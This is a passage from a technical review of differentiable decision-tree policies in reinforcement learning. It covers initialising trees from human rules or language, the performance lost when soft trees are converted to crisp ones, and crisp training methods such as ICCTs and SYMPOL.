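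The outcome depended a lot on who wrote the rules. After training, the middle half of the participants' scores spanned 29 points, compared with 7.9 for the random start. The menu also helped the participants, because someone had already worked out which tests would be useful, and chasing the nearest fire is an obvious strategy. The study therefore shows that people can supply good starting rules for an intuitive task when they have a well-chosen menu of tests, but not that they could do so for a task like LunarLander, where even a researcher's rules made no clear difference.

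### Rules in plain language

Building a tree from a menu may still put some people off. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that translates a person's ordinary English description of a policy into a starting tree. The paper appeared in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2023.

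The study used two simple driving tasks. In the first, a taxi driver chooses between a city with plenty of passengers but possible traffic and a village with no traffic but a possible wait. In the second, a car has to travel fast along a three-lane highway without crashing. Online workers saw pictures of a task, built a tree of up to four levels from a fixed list of tests and actions, and then described the tree in words. This produced 400 pairs of trees and descriptions. The descriptions averaged 81 words for the taxi task and 92 for the highway task.

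The translation model, HAN2Tree, is a neural network that combines the words of each sentence into a summary, then combines those into a summary of the whole description. It then builds the tree from the root down, picking one of about 20 possible tests and actions at each node. Each test adds two new branches. A fixed table converts each test into the weights and threshold of a soft node, as in ProLoNets, and PPO then trains the tree.

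HAN2Tree reproduced the whole tree exactly for 86.30% of the taxi descriptions and 80.38% of the highway descriptions. A simpler existing model for producing trees did almost as well, at 86.04% and 80.11%. Some errors still left a sensible policy. In one case, the model replaced "drive to the city" with a check of the village's waiting time followed by a drive to the city.

These accuracies may be too optimistic. Tambwekar and colleagues expanded the data to about 2,000 examples by paraphrasing the descriptions before splitting them into training and test sets. Unless they kept all versions of a description together, the model may have been trained on close paraphrases of its test examples. The workers also wrote their descriptions after building the trees, so the text tends to follow the tree's structure. Tambwekar and colleagues concede that the model may do worse on instructions that people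 write freely.

Starting soft trees from language improved their rewards modestly at most. The table compares these trees with soft trees that started at random. The early score is the average over the first 100 episodes, and the best score is the highest average over any 100 episodes.

| Starting tree | Taxi, early | Taxi, best | Highway, early | Highway, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From language | 4.04 ± 0.32 | 8.79 ± 0.17 | −1.28 ± 0.27 | 10.00 ± 0.41 |
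| Random | 3.45 ± 0.28 | 8.26 ± 0.12 | −1.49 ± 0.18 | 9.81 ± 0.43 |

On the highway task, both differences are smaller than the standard errors of the scores for trees started from language. Those scores also come from the best five of 10 to 15 starting trees. Tambwekar and colleagues describe no such selection for the random trees, so the selection alone could account for the advantage. The experiment shows that starting from language need not harm training, but it doesn't show that a typical description improves the final policy.

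### Whether the rules stay readable

Before training, the person who wrote the rules can read the tree, because every node is a test they wrote. Nothing in training keeps it readable. As the CartPole update showed, a single step can put weight on every feature whose value isn't zero. Growing the tree makes it even harder to read, because each new test starts with random weights on all the features, and FindAndDefeatZerglings has 37. Neither method includes a penalty, like the one in Yang's training objective, to keep each test to a few features.

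Silva and Gombolay measured how far the trees moved from the original rules. They calculated the mean squared difference between the current and starting parameters at several points during training on CartPole, LunarLander and FindAndDefeatZerglings. The trees moved steadily away from the rules, and Silva and Gombolay take this as evidence that training produces new policies instead of repeating what people wrote. This movement also means that the original rules no longer describe exactly what the agent does. But the measure doesn't show whether the rules are still easy to read. Moving a threshold from 0 to 0.5 changes a parameter a lot but leaves the rule just as readable. Adding small weights on 36 other features barely affects the measure, yet it makes the rule much harder to follow.

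A more direct test would ask people to predict the actions of a trained tree that began as their own rules. Neither research group reports one. The closest is a 231-participant study in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the language paper. Participants used different kinds of explanation to predict what a car would do, but the trees came from the set that people had written, not from trained policies. The same version also shows one trained tree, converted into a crisp tree with one feature per test, next to the rules it started from. The conversion makes the tree readable again, but it can also change how the agent acts.

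## Converting a soft tree into a crisp one and what is lost

Silva and colleagues convert a trained soft tree into a crisp one in four steps:

1. In every node, keep the feature with the largest weight and drop the others.
2. Divide the node's threshold by that weight, so that the test compares the feature with a number in the feature's own units.
3. Replace the sigmoid with a step, so that each state takes only one branch.
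4. In every leaf, keep only the most probable action.

If feature j has the largest weight, the node changes from

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(w \cdot x - b)\big) \quad \text{to} \quad x_j > \frac{b}{w_j}.$$

For example, "3 times the angle plus the angular velocity is above 0.3" becomes "the angle is above 0.1". The steepness β disappears because it affects how sharply the node switches, not the threshold at which it switches. The procedure uses no further training or data, so it can't correct the crisp tree if that tree acts differently from the soft one.

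### Dropped features

Ding and colleagues quote a short rule from the OpenAI Gym leaderboard that balances the pole in CartPole by pushing right if 3θ + θ̇ is above 0 and left otherwise, where θ is the pole's angle and θ̇ its angular velocity. The conversion keeps only the angle, which has the larger weight, so the rule becomes "push right if θ is above 0". Suppose the pole leans right by 0.05 radians and is swinging left at 0.5 radians per second. The sum is 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.35, so the original rule pushes left, which slows the swing. The converted rule pushes right and speeds it up.

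The feature with the largest weight isn't necessarily the most important, because the features have different units. An episode ends when the angle exceeds about 0.21 radians, so 3θ never gets far above 0.6. A single push changes the angular velocity by about 0.3 radians per second. In the example, the angular velocity contributed more than three times as much to the sum as the angle did, yet the conversion drops it. Dividing each feature by its typical spread before training makes the weights comparable, but no scaling helps if the test depends on both features. Ding and colleagues scale the features this way in some of their experiments with reward, using 3,000 episodes from a trained policy to measure the spreads.

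The new threshold can also be wrong, because dividing by one weight treats the dropped features as zero. Suppose a LunarLander node tests whether height plus twice the vertical speed is above 0.2. The conversion gives "vertical speed is above 0.1", which is true only while the craft is climbing. But at a height of 1, the original test is true for any vertical speed above −0.4. Using the average height instead of zero would correct part of this error, but requires recorded states.

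### Lost averages

Making a soft tree crisp can change the action it chooses even if every node keeps all its weights, because the average over the leaves and the most probable leaf can give different actions the highest probability. For example, if two leaves with path probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give action A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the soft tree gives A a probability of 0.375, so the other action, B, is more probable. The crisp tree uses only the first leaf and chooses A.

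Keeping only the most probable action in each leaf changes the policy most where the action probabilities are nearly equal. If a CartPole leaf gives "push right" a probability of 0.52, an agent that samples its actions pushes both ways about equally often, and the pushes roughly cancel out. After conversion, the agent always pushes right at that leaf, and a constant push in one direction tips the pole past its limit in about nine steps.

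Trained trees can depend heavily on averaging. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, print a soft CartPole tree whose root computes

$$\sigma(-1.14\,x - 0.30\,\dot{x} + 0.94\,\theta + 0.11\,\dot{\theta} + 0.99),$$

where x is the cart's position and ẋ its velocity. When the cart is near the centre and the pole is upright and almost still, the first four terms are close to zero and the result is about 0.73. The other branch therefore still has more than a quarter of the weight in the states that a good policy visits most. A crisp root ignores that branch in all of them.

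### Negative weights

Silva and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both write the rule as choosing the feature with the largest signed weight, not the largest absolute weight. At the root above, this rule chooses the angle, with a weight of 0.94, although the position's weight of −1.14 has a larger absolute value. Keeping only the angle gives the test "θ is above −1.05". The episode ends long before the pole tilts that far, so the test is true in every state and the root no longer separates any states.

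A conversion that chooses the feature by the magnitude of its weight must also reverse the comparison when that weight is negative. With position x as the only feature, the root's condition is −1.14x + 0.99 > 0, or x < 0.87. The printed procedure divides the threshold by the weight and then sets the weight to 1, which would give x > 0.87 and swap the two branches.

The printed rule does the most harm when all of a node's weights are negative. For example, a tree might push left if −3θ − θ̇ is above 0 and right otherwise. Except at exactly zero, this is the same policy as the leaderboard rule, and nothing in training favors either form. Since −1 is larger than −3, the printed rule keeps the angular velocity and produces "push left if θ̇ is above 0", which always moves the cart the wrong way for a swinging pole. Neither paper explains how its program handles negative weights, so the formula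 may be loose notation for a program that handles them correctly.

### Scores after training on reward

Silva and colleagues converted their best soft trees and rule lists on each of their four tasks. As a baseline, they used a standard algorithm to fit an ordinary tree to states and actions recorded from the best model on each task.

| Task | Soft tree | Crisp tree | Soft rule list | Crisp rule list | Tree fitted to records |
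|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 499.5 ± 0.8 | 500 ± 0 | 414.4 ± 63.9 | 66.3 ± 18.5 |
| LunarLander | 97.9 ± 10.5 | −88 ± 20.4 | 84.5 ± 13.6 | −78.4 ± 32.2 | −280.9 ± 60.6 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 ± 3.8 | −36.4 ± 2.6 | −32.3 ± 4.8 | −39.8 ± 1.8 | −67.9 ± 7.9 |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | 6.6 ± 1.1 | 4.2 ± 1.6 | 11.3 ± 1.4 | 0.7 ± 1.3 | −3.0 ± 0.0 |

The reward lost in conversion ranges from almost nothing on CartPole to 186 points on LunarLander, where the crisp tree is far from landing reliably. The wildfire-tracking tree converts well, probably because each of its tests needs only one feature. Because the fires spread northwest, the crisp tree checks only how far north and west they are and never outputs a move south or east.

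Rule lists lose more performance than trees when made crisp on three of the four tasks. In the StarCraft II game, the soft list was the best model, but its crisp version scored far below the crisp tree. The list's shape is a plausible reason. If the first rule of a soft list applies to a state with probability 0.6, the remaining rules still determine 40% of the output, whereas in the crisp list the first rule determines all of it.

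Silva and colleagues emphasize that their crisp trees score up to seven times as much as the fitted trees. That ratio comes from CartPole, where the fitted trees' score of 66.3 is a weak baseline. Marton and colleagues fitted ordinary trees to 25 episodes played by a neural network, and the trees averaged 446 at depth five and 476 at depth eight. The threefold improvement that Silva and colleagues report for LunarLander is the ratio of two negative scores, which has no useful meaning. The crisp trees still beat the fitted trees on all four tasks.

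### Scores after imitation

Ding and colleagues found much larger losses from conversion on CartPole. They trained soft trees to imitate hand-written controllers, with five runs for each setting. The table shows each tree's fidelity and return before and after conversion.

| Task and depth | Fidelity, soft | Fidelity, crisp | Return, soft | Return, crisp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 2 | 94.1% | 49.7% | 500 | 39.9 |
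| CartPole, 3 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 500 | 42.5 |
| CartPole, 4 | 94.3% | 50.1% | 500 | 40.4 |
| LunarLander, 4 | 85.4% | 54.8% | 58.2 | −237.1 |
| LunarLander, 5 | 87.6% | 51.6% | 191.3 | −93.7 |
| LunarLander, 6 | 88.7% | 60.2% | 193.4 | −172.4 |
| LunarLander, 7 | 88.9% | 62.7% | 194.2 | −233.4 |

The crisp CartPole trees probably didn't act at random, even though a fidelity of 50% with two actions is no better than guessing. Their scores fit the rule "push right if θ is above 0". Near balance, a single push often changes the sign of 3θ + θ̇, so a controller using this sum switches direction on almost every step. The angle changes much more slowly, so the angle-only rule repeats the same push for several steps and matches the controller's action about half the time. By the time the angle changes sign, the pole is already moving fast. Each swing is therefore wider than the last, and the pole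 falls after a few dozen steps. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, and Ding and colleagues do not test it.

On LunarLander, making the trees deeper didn't prevent losses from conversion. The crisp tree of depth five had the lowest fidelity and the best return, while the tree of depth seven had the highest fidelity and almost the worst return. The returns vary by more than 60 points at every depth, so the order may be partly chance, but fidelity is not enough to predict how well a converted tree performs.

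### Measurements with reward training and larger trees

Marton and colleagues trained soft trees of depth six to eight with PPO on five control tasks, then converted them to crisp trees. They also replaced the usual sigmoid and softmax with functions that can output exact zeros, to improve the conversion. Each score in the table is an average over five training runs with five test episodes each.

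| Task | Soft tree | Crisp tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 128 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 |
| LunarLander | −124 | −221 |
| MountainCar with continuous actions | −4 | −10 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 |

The results on CartPole, Acrobot and Pendulum are the most informative. In MountainCar, the soft tree hadn't learned to climb the hill, so the conversion could do little damage, and its LunarLander policy was already poor before conversion. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line, and it loses a point for each step. In Pendulum, it has to swing a pendulum up and hold it there, with penalties for tilt, speed and effort.

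Performance on Pendulum may drop so much because its actions are continuous. A soft tree can average the torques of two leaves, but a crisp tree can apply only the torques stored in its leaves. High steepness alone didn't prevent this loss, since the Pendulum trees had a steepness of 10, the highest of the five tasks.

Marton and colleagues chose the settings that gave the soft tree the best return, which did not protect against losses when the tree was converted. They searched steepness values from 1 to 100 and selected 1, the softest, for CartPole, LunarLander and MountainCar. They might have selected different settings if they had scored the converted trees instead.

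Pruning after the conversion removed every test whose outcome was already certain, either because of an earlier test or because the threshold lay outside the feature's range. A full tree of depth seven has 255 nodes, counting tests and leaves, but the converted CartPole trees kept only 14.2 on average. The MountainCar trees kept three, one test and two leaves. Most of the trained tests therefore had no effect once they were crisp.

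Converting the tree also lowered scores in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds where the agent has to reach a goal square and can score up to 1. On a small map with lava, the score fell from 0.839 to 0.262, and on a larger one from 0.953 to 0.381. On the DistShift map it fell only from 0.954 to 0.932, probably because the goal and the lava never move there and a fixed route is enough. With advantage actor-critic, a policy-gradient method without PPO's clipping, the CartPole score fell from 500 to 11, which is barely better than always pushing the cart in the same direction.

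Marton and colleagues summarize the loss with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Values above 0.8 usually count as large, and the converted soft trees averaged 3.1. Cohen's d is hard to interpret here because it compares the trained model's score on validation episodes with the final model's score on test episodes, so it can be large even without a conversion. A plain neural network, which was not converted, had a value of 1.2 on Pendulum. The measure also depends on how consistent the scores are. On LunarLander, trees fitted to the network's play lost 453 points at depth five and 406 at depth eight, but the smaller loss had the larger Cohen's d, 8.2 against 4.8. The returns themselves are easier to judge. Marton's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, repeats the same measurements, so it doesn't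 add independent evidence.

These results also reverse the ranking that Silva and colleagues found. On all five control tasks, ordinary trees fitted to a neural network's play scored higher than the converted soft trees. Part of the gap reflects the policies they started from, because the network averaged 241 on LunarLander while the soft tree averaged −124 before conversion. On CartPole, however, the network and the soft tree both scored 500, yet the fitted trees scored at least 446 and the converted trees scored 128.

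### Why the CartPole results disagree

All three groups started from soft trees that scored 500 on CartPole. Silva and colleagues report a score of 499.5 after conversion, Marton and colleagues 128, and Ding and colleagues about 40. None of the papers isolates the cause of this variation, so it can only be inferred from differences between their methods.

One such difference is that Silva and colleagues trained on reward, while Ding and colleagues trained their tree to imitate a controller. The imitation data includes few near-falls, so the tree may not have learned what to do when its crisp version lets the pole swing. But training on reward is not enough to prevent the loss, since Marton and colleagues also trained on reward, with PPO, and still lost three quarters of the return. Ding and colleagues trained soft trees on reward as well, but they don't report scores for them before and after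 conversion.

Selection could explain more of the gap, because Silva and colleagues tried five tree sizes and present the best, while the other two groups report averages over runs. Their best soft tree for CartPole has only one test, but the crisp CartPole tree they print in full has two redundant tests besides the ones it needs, so it can't have come from a tree with one test. A single test on one feature also couldn't use both the angle and the angular velocity. The score of 499.5 therefore probably belongs to a larger tree than the one they call best. If they chose that tree because it converted well, the score shows what the procedure can achieve rather than its usual result.

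Mishandled signs are a less likely explanation for Ding and colleagues' low scores. The sign of a node's weights is arbitrary, so this error should ruin only some runs. Their crisp trees scored about equally badly at every depth, with averages between 39.9 and 42.5 and spreads of about 8. Dropping the angular velocity would explain such uniformly low scores. The quickest way to check would be to convert the same saved trees several times, changing only how the procedure picks the feature and treats its sign.

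### The cascading tree

Ding and colleagues designed the cascading decision tree to keep useful combinations of features through the conversion. It consists of two soft trees in sequence. The first, a feature tree, tests the original features, but each of its leaves holds a few weighted sums of the state instead of action probabilities:

$$f_k = \tilde{w}_k \cdot x, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

The second, an action tree, tests these sums, and its leaves hold action probabilities. Every leaf of the feature tree leads to the same action tree. The agent uses the most probable leaf of each tree.

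The idea came from the hand-written LunarLander controller, which uses different formulas for its two targets in different situations but then always chooses the action in the same way. An ordinary tree has to repeat that last part under each of its branches, whereas a cascading tree stores it once. With R features, O actions, a feature tree of depth $d_1$ and an action tree of depth $d_2$, the number of parameters is

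$$N = (R+1)(2^{d_1}-1) + KR\,2^{d_1} + (K+1)(2^{d_2}-1) + O\,2^{d_2}.$$

On CartPole, a cascading decision tree with K = 2 and depths of one and two has 38 parameters, compared with 51 for a soft tree of depth three.

The conversion can apply to the feature tree, the action tree, or both. After conversion, each test in the feature tree uses one original feature, but the tree's leaves still contain weighted sums. Each test in a converted action tree uses one sum. The table gives fidelity and return for each case. "2+3" means a feature tree of depth two and an action tree of depth three.

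| Task and depths | Both soft | Feature tree crisp | Action tree crisp | Both crisp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 1+2 | 95.4%, 500 | 94.4%, 500 | 84.1%, 500 | 83.8%, 497.8 |
| CartPole, 2+1 | 95.6%, 500 | 92.7%, 500 | 88.4%, 500 | 89.0%, 500 |
| CartPole, 2+2 | 96.6%, 500 | 91.6%, 500 | 82.9%, 494.8 | 81.9%, 488.8 |
| LunarLander, 2+2 | 88.2%, 107.4 | 78.0%, −126.9 | 68.3%, −301.6 | 64.4%, −229.7 |
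| LunarLander, 2+3 | 88.3%, 168.5 | 70.2%, −9.7 | 40.7%, −106.3 | 35.9%, −130.2 |
| LunarLander, 3+2 | 90.4%, 199.5 | 72.2%, −14.2 | 78.1%, 150.8 | 64.6%, 7.1 |
| LunarLander, 3+3 | 90.4%, 173.0 | 72.0%, −55.3 | 58.7%, −91.5 | 46.8%, −210.5 |

On CartPole, the cascading tree loses little return when it is converted to a crisp one. The crisp 2+2 tree disagrees with its teacher in about 18% of states and still scores 488.8, so many of these disagreements must be harmless. The ordinary soft trees lose far more return because their crisp versions repeat the same kind of error until the pole falls.

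The weighted sums probably explain the advantage. When Ding and colleagues trained a 1+2 cascading tree on reward, both of its sums depended mainly on the angle and the angular velocity. Its crisp version pushed left when roughly wθ + θ̇ < 0, with w positive, and right otherwise. This is nearly the leaderboard rule. An ordinary soft tree can learn the same sum in a single node, but the standard conversion breaks it up.

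The comparison favours the cascading tree because, once both trees are made crisp, only the cascading tree can still add features together. The two are close in size, with 32 parameters for the crisp 1+2 cascading tree and 30 for the crisp version of the depth-three soft tree. Ding and colleagues don't test a soft tree that keeps all its weights when made crisp. Such a tree might have done as well on CartPole without the second stage.

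The benefit is much less certain on LunarLander. The best fully crisp version averaged 7.1, with a spread of 173.6, and the others scored below −130. Converting only one part usually ruined the policy too. The exception was the 3+2 tree, which scored 150.8 with a crisp action tree, down from 199.5 before conversion. Adding one level to that action tree lowered the corresponding score to −91.5, so the good result may be partly due to luck.

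### Steeper nodes and frozen oblique trees

Moayyedi and Yang "freeze" the soft tree, as they call it, by making only its nodes and leaves crisp and keeping all the weights, which produces an oblique tree. Since freezing drops no features, any loss comes from no longer averaging. Their preliminary classification experiment measures this loss at different levels of steepness.

| Steepness during training | Soft tree | Frozen tree | Loss in points |
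|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.01 | 46.90% | 27.05% | 19.85 |
| Fixed at 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% | 7.25 |
| Fixed at 100 | 77.55% | 76.05% | 1.50 |
| Rising from 0.01 to 100 | 80.70% | 80.65% | 0.05 |
| Rising from 1 to 100 | 91.85% | 91.80% | 0.05 |

A fixed high steepness makes the conversion safer but harms the training. Raising the steepness gradually avoids both problems. If training has S stages, the steepness at stage s is

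$$\beta_s = \beta_0 \left(\frac{\beta_{\max}}{\beta_0}\right)^{s/S}.$$

Going from 1 to 100 in 100 stages requires an increase of about 4.7% per stage. By the end, the soft tree already acts almost like a crisp one, and gradient descent has had time to adjust the leaves to the sharper tests.

Steeper nodes don't help with dropped features, though. A node that tests 3θ + θ̇ with a steepness of 100 is nearly crisp, but replacing the sum with θ still gives the wrong action when the pole is swinging back. The weights themselves have to become sparse first. Moayyedi and Yang therefore add a penalty to the training objective that is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values:

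$$\lambda \sum_i \sum_j |w_{ij}|,$$

where i runs over the tests and j over the features. The penalty pushes unhelpful weights towards zero and leaves the thresholds alone. If one weight survives in a node, the frozen test is axis-aligned and the conversion has nothing left to drop.

The penalty partly counteracts the steepness schedule, because smaller weights make a node softer. Qiqi Yang's penalty on tests that use many features avoids this conflict because it depends on each feature's share of the weights, not on the size of the weights.

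After freezing, Moayyedi and Yang simplify the tree in three ways. If all of a node's weights are close to zero, its threshold alone decides the branch, so they remove the node. They also remove branches that no state can reach. For example, a state with $x_1 + x_2$ above 5 can't pass a later test that requires the same sum to be at most 0. They find these contradictions with a linear program, a standard method for checking whether a set of linear conditions can all hold. Finally, they merge neighbouring leaves that hold the same action. Contradictory paths were common in the classification experiment, where many nodes disappeared even when the cut-off for near-zero weights was only $10^{-8}$.

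In the bridge-repair task, these steps reduced a tree with 1,023 tests to a single test. Let $s_1$ be the share of the girders' length in the best condition and $s_2$ the share in the second-best. The policy chooses repair every year in which

$$5.72\,s_1 - 0.663\,s_2 - 3.88 \le 0,$$

and maintenance in every other year. Over 1,000 test episodes, its average cost was 1,594 units, compared with 1,577 for the soft tree. The difference of 17 is smaller than the standard error of either average.

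Even one oblique test is easy to misread. The weight on $s_2$ is so small that the rule is nearly axis-aligned, and the policy repairs the girders when less than roughly 70% of their length is in the best condition. Moayyedi and Yang suggest that maintenance may be enough when more of the girders are in the best condition than in the second-best. But with 60% in the best condition and 30% in the second-best, the left side is about −0.65 and the policy chooses repair.

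A crisp policy of this size is easy to edit. Moayyedi and Yang added a rule by hand that requires rehabilitation when more than 10% of the length is in the worst condition. In a new set of 1,000 episodes, the rule lowered the average cost from 1,591 to 1,561 units. Two conventional methods cost more in the same test. A policy from dynamic programming, which treats the whole bridge as being in its most common condition, averaged 2,133 units, and a genetic algorithm that set thresholds on the bridge's reliability averaged 1,759.

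The bridge result shows that freezing can preserve a policy trained on reward, but the task is an easy one for the method. If a single test performs almost as well as 1,023, the soft tree had learned little that conversion could destroy. LunarLander would be harder, because the standard procedure failed there in all three sets of experiments. Moayyedi and Yang also don't report a bridge policy trained without the rising steepness, so the evidence that raising the steepness prevents the loss comes from classification. Methods such as Marton and colleagues' SYMPOL avoid conversion by making the tree's decisions crisp during training.

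## Training with crisp decisions from the start

A tree that makes crisp decisions throughout training needs no conversion afterwards, but its tests have no useful gradient. Most researchers use the gradient of a soft test instead. Others rewrite the tree as a network that has a usable gradient, or fit a new tree after every batch of play.

### The straight-through estimator in one node

Suppose a node's value before the sigmoid is 0.4. A soft node would send the state right with probability σ(0.4) = 0.60. With a straight-through estimator, the forward pass rounds 0.60 to 1, so the state goes only right. The backward pass ignores the rounding and uses the sigmoid's slope, 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, instead of the true slope of zero. If the right leaf gives "push right" a probability of 0.9 and the left leaf gives it 0.1, the agent pushes right with probability 0.9. The gradient of that probability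 with respect to the node's value is computed as 0.24 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.19, as if the node were soft.

The same technique can choose which feature a node tests. The node keeps a score for every feature and tests only the one with the highest score, but the backward pass uses the gradient of a softmax over all the scores. The scores of unused features therefore also receive gradients, so one of them can become the highest and change which feature the node tests.

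This gradient is biased, so averaging it over more data does not remove its error. Suppose a node sends three states right, with values 0.1, 1.5 and 1.5 above the threshold. The first state would do better on the left and the other two belong on the right, with the same difference in return between the two sides for each state. The ideal update would raise the threshold by, say, 0.2, which would move only the first state. But the estimator weights each state by the sigmoid's slope, which is 0.25 for the first and 0.15 for each of the others. The other two have a combined weight of 0.30, so the update lowers the threshold instead. In a soft tree, this would make those two states go right more reliably, but in the crisp tree they already go right every time, so the update gains nothing and leaves the first state further from the correct side.

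Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, tested the effect of this bias on a tree that predicts numbers. They copied a known tree of depth five, changed only the two weights in its root, and trained those weights on 30,000 examples from the original tree. With a straight-through estimator, the weights settled at the wrong values. A method that averages the two best leaves moved them steadily towards the correct values.

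Even with an accurate gradient, a change near the top of a crisp tree can disrupt training. The root of a tree of depth seven divides 128 leaves into two groups of 64. If the root switches from testing the pole's angle to testing the cart's velocity, it suddenly sends many states to tests and leaves that were trained on other states. A soft tree would make the switch gradually, so both groups would contribute and could adapt along the way. Marton and colleagues consider such changes near the top the main cause of instability in crisp trees, and say the problem is worse in reinforcement learning because the data also change with the policy.

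### Single-feature tests with formulas in the leaves

*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) used straight-through estimators for tasks with continuous actions, such as a steering angle. The method converts its interpretable continuous control trees from soft to crisp at every training step, so the tree that acts is always crisp.

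In the paper's example, a node has weights of 2 and 1, a threshold of 1 and a steepness of 1, and the state is [2, 3]. A softmax over the absolute weights favors the first feature, so a one-hot vector keeps that feature and removes the second. The node's value is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, the sigmoid gives 0.95, and rounding gives 1, so the state takes the "yes" branch. The one-hot selection and the rounding both use a straight-through estimator. The procedure also reverses the comparison when the remaining weight is negative, but the printed rules for converting soft trees omit this step.

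Each leaf holds a linear formula for the action instead of a constant. A second set of learned scores limits the formula to a chosen number of features. In one LunarLander tree with a single feature per formula, a leaf sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2, and the side engines to 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5. During training, which uses soft actor-critic, the agent samples its action from a normal distribution centered on the formula's result. After training, it uses the result directly.

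Paleja and colleagues tested the trees on six tasks, with five training runs each. Two were CartPole and LunarLander with adjustable forces. In a third, a car had to stay in a curving lane. In the other three, one car had to smooth the flow of traffic among simulated human drivers on a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring and a figure-8 track.

Trees whose leaf formulas include every feature give the cleanest comparison with conversion, because all three versions have the same number of leaves in each task.

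| Task | Crisp from the start | Soft tree | Soft tree after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, adjustable force | 1,000 | 1,000 | 84 |
| LunarLander, adjustable engines | 300.5 | 289.0 | −126.6 |
| Lane keeping | 476.6 | 469.7 | −39,826 |
| Single-lane ring | 120.7 | 120.1 | 97.9 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,248.6 | 1,243.8 | 639.6 |
| Figure-8 | 994.1 | 1,010.9 | 245.5 |

Trees trained with crisp decisions scored almost as well as soft trees, and on most tasks they avoided the large drop in score caused by converting a soft tree to a crisp one after training. Trees with constant leaves show the same pattern, but the comparison is less even because the converted tree for CartPole had two leaves and the one trained crisp had 32. On the four driving tasks, both kinds of tree had 16 leaves, and the converted trees still scored far lower, for example 322.9 against 1,003.8 on the figure-8 track.

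The next table compares the more readable versions with trees distilled from a network by DAgger and with the best of three networks of different sizes.

| Task | Constant leaves | Two features per formula | Distilled tree | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, adjustable force | 984.0 | 1,000 | 776.6 | 1,000 |
| LunarLander, adjustable engines | 192.4 | 258.4 | 184.7 | 298.5 |
| Lane keeping | 374.2 | 458.5 | 395.2 | 478.2 |
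| Single-lane ring | 120.5 | 121.9 | 121.5 | 121.8 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,271.7 | 1,280.4 | 1,249.4 | 1,239.5 |
| Figure-8 | 1,003.8 | 1,088.6 | 1,113.8 | 1,104.3 |

Paleja and colleagues report that their trees outperform networks by up to 33% with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. The 33% is the tree's advantage on the multi-lane ring over the average of three networks, two of which did badly. Its advantage over the best network is 3%. That network had 3,266 parameters, 16 times as many as the tree with two features per formula. The ratios of 300 to 600 are for a network with 83,458 parameters.

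Much of the trees' performance comes from the formulas in their leaves. On LunarLander, trees with eight leaves scored an average of 190.1 with one feature per formula, 258.4 with two, 275.8 with three and 300.5 with all eight features. Adding leaves while keeping two features per formula helped only slightly. Trees with constant leaves clearly beat distilled ones on only two of the six tasks, CartPole and the multi-lane ring, so the results don't show a general advantage over distillation when the leaves are equally simple.

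Paleja and colleagues also ran a figure-8 policy at the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory, where the tree drove one of 14 small robot cars. A display highlighted the branch it was following at each moment. The demonstration shows that the policy can run on physical robots, but it didn't measure the policy's performance against other policies.

An extended version, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), adds driving tasks modelled on two American highways and a study with 34 people. It also proves that the trees can approximate any continuous control policy if they are deep enough. The proof does not show that training will find such a tree or that a person could read one of the necessary size.

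### SYMPOL's encoding and training schedule

Marton and colleagues designed SYMPOL to learn axis-aligned trees with simple leaves. A leaf holds action probabilities or, for continuous actions, the mean of a normal distribution. Because the leaves contain no formulas, the policy depends more on its tests, so stable training matters more.

An ordinary node stores one feature and one threshold. A SYMPOL node stores a score and a threshold for every feature. If feature j has the highest score, the node computes

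$$S(x) = \big\lfloor \sigma(x_j - \tau_j) \big\rceil,$$

where $\tau_j$ is that feature's threshold and the outer brackets stand for rounding to 0 or 1. Suppose a CartPole node has scores of 0.9 for the angle and 0.8 for the angular velocity, with thresholds of 0.05 and −0.1. It tests whether the angle is above 0.05. If training raises the second score above the first, the node switches to testing whether the angular velocity is above −0.1. It does not carry the angle's threshold over to a feature with different units.

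A CartPole tree of depth seven therefore stores 508 scores and 508 thresholds for its 127 tests, but the crisp tree uses only 127 of the thresholds at any time. By the formula, only the threshold in use at a node receives a gradient, so when the node switches to another feature, it starts with whatever threshold that feature had when the node last used it.

Marton and colleagues made three changes to keep training stable:

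- **Growing batches.** The number of steps the agent plays between updates doubles in stages, up to 128 times its initial value, and the number of steps in each gradient calculation grows at the same rate. A run that starts with 128 steps would end with 16,384. Small batches let the tree change quickly at first, while large ones make later gradients less noisy and cover more varied situations.
- **Selective weight decay.** At each update, the training program slightly shrinks the feature scores and leaf values. Smaller scores lie closer together, so another feature can overtake the leader more easily. The program leaves the thresholds alone, because shrinking a threshold would change its test for no good reason.
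- **A neural critic.** The critic is an ordinary network, as in the bridge-repair policy.

In an ablation study, they undid these changes one at a time to see what each contributed. They tested a fixed number of steps between updates, a fixed batch size, no weight decay, and the same architecture for actor and critic. Each version had a lower average score across the control tasks. None of them replaced the straight-through estimator, so the study doesn't show how much its bias hurts performance.

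### SYMPOL's scores and tree sizes

Marton and colleagues trained every model for a million steps with PPO. The table compares SYMPOL's average scores with those of the converted soft trees from the previous section. The distilled trees learned from the neural network whose scores are in the last column.

| Task | SYMPOL | Converted soft tree | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
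| CartPole | 500 | 128 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
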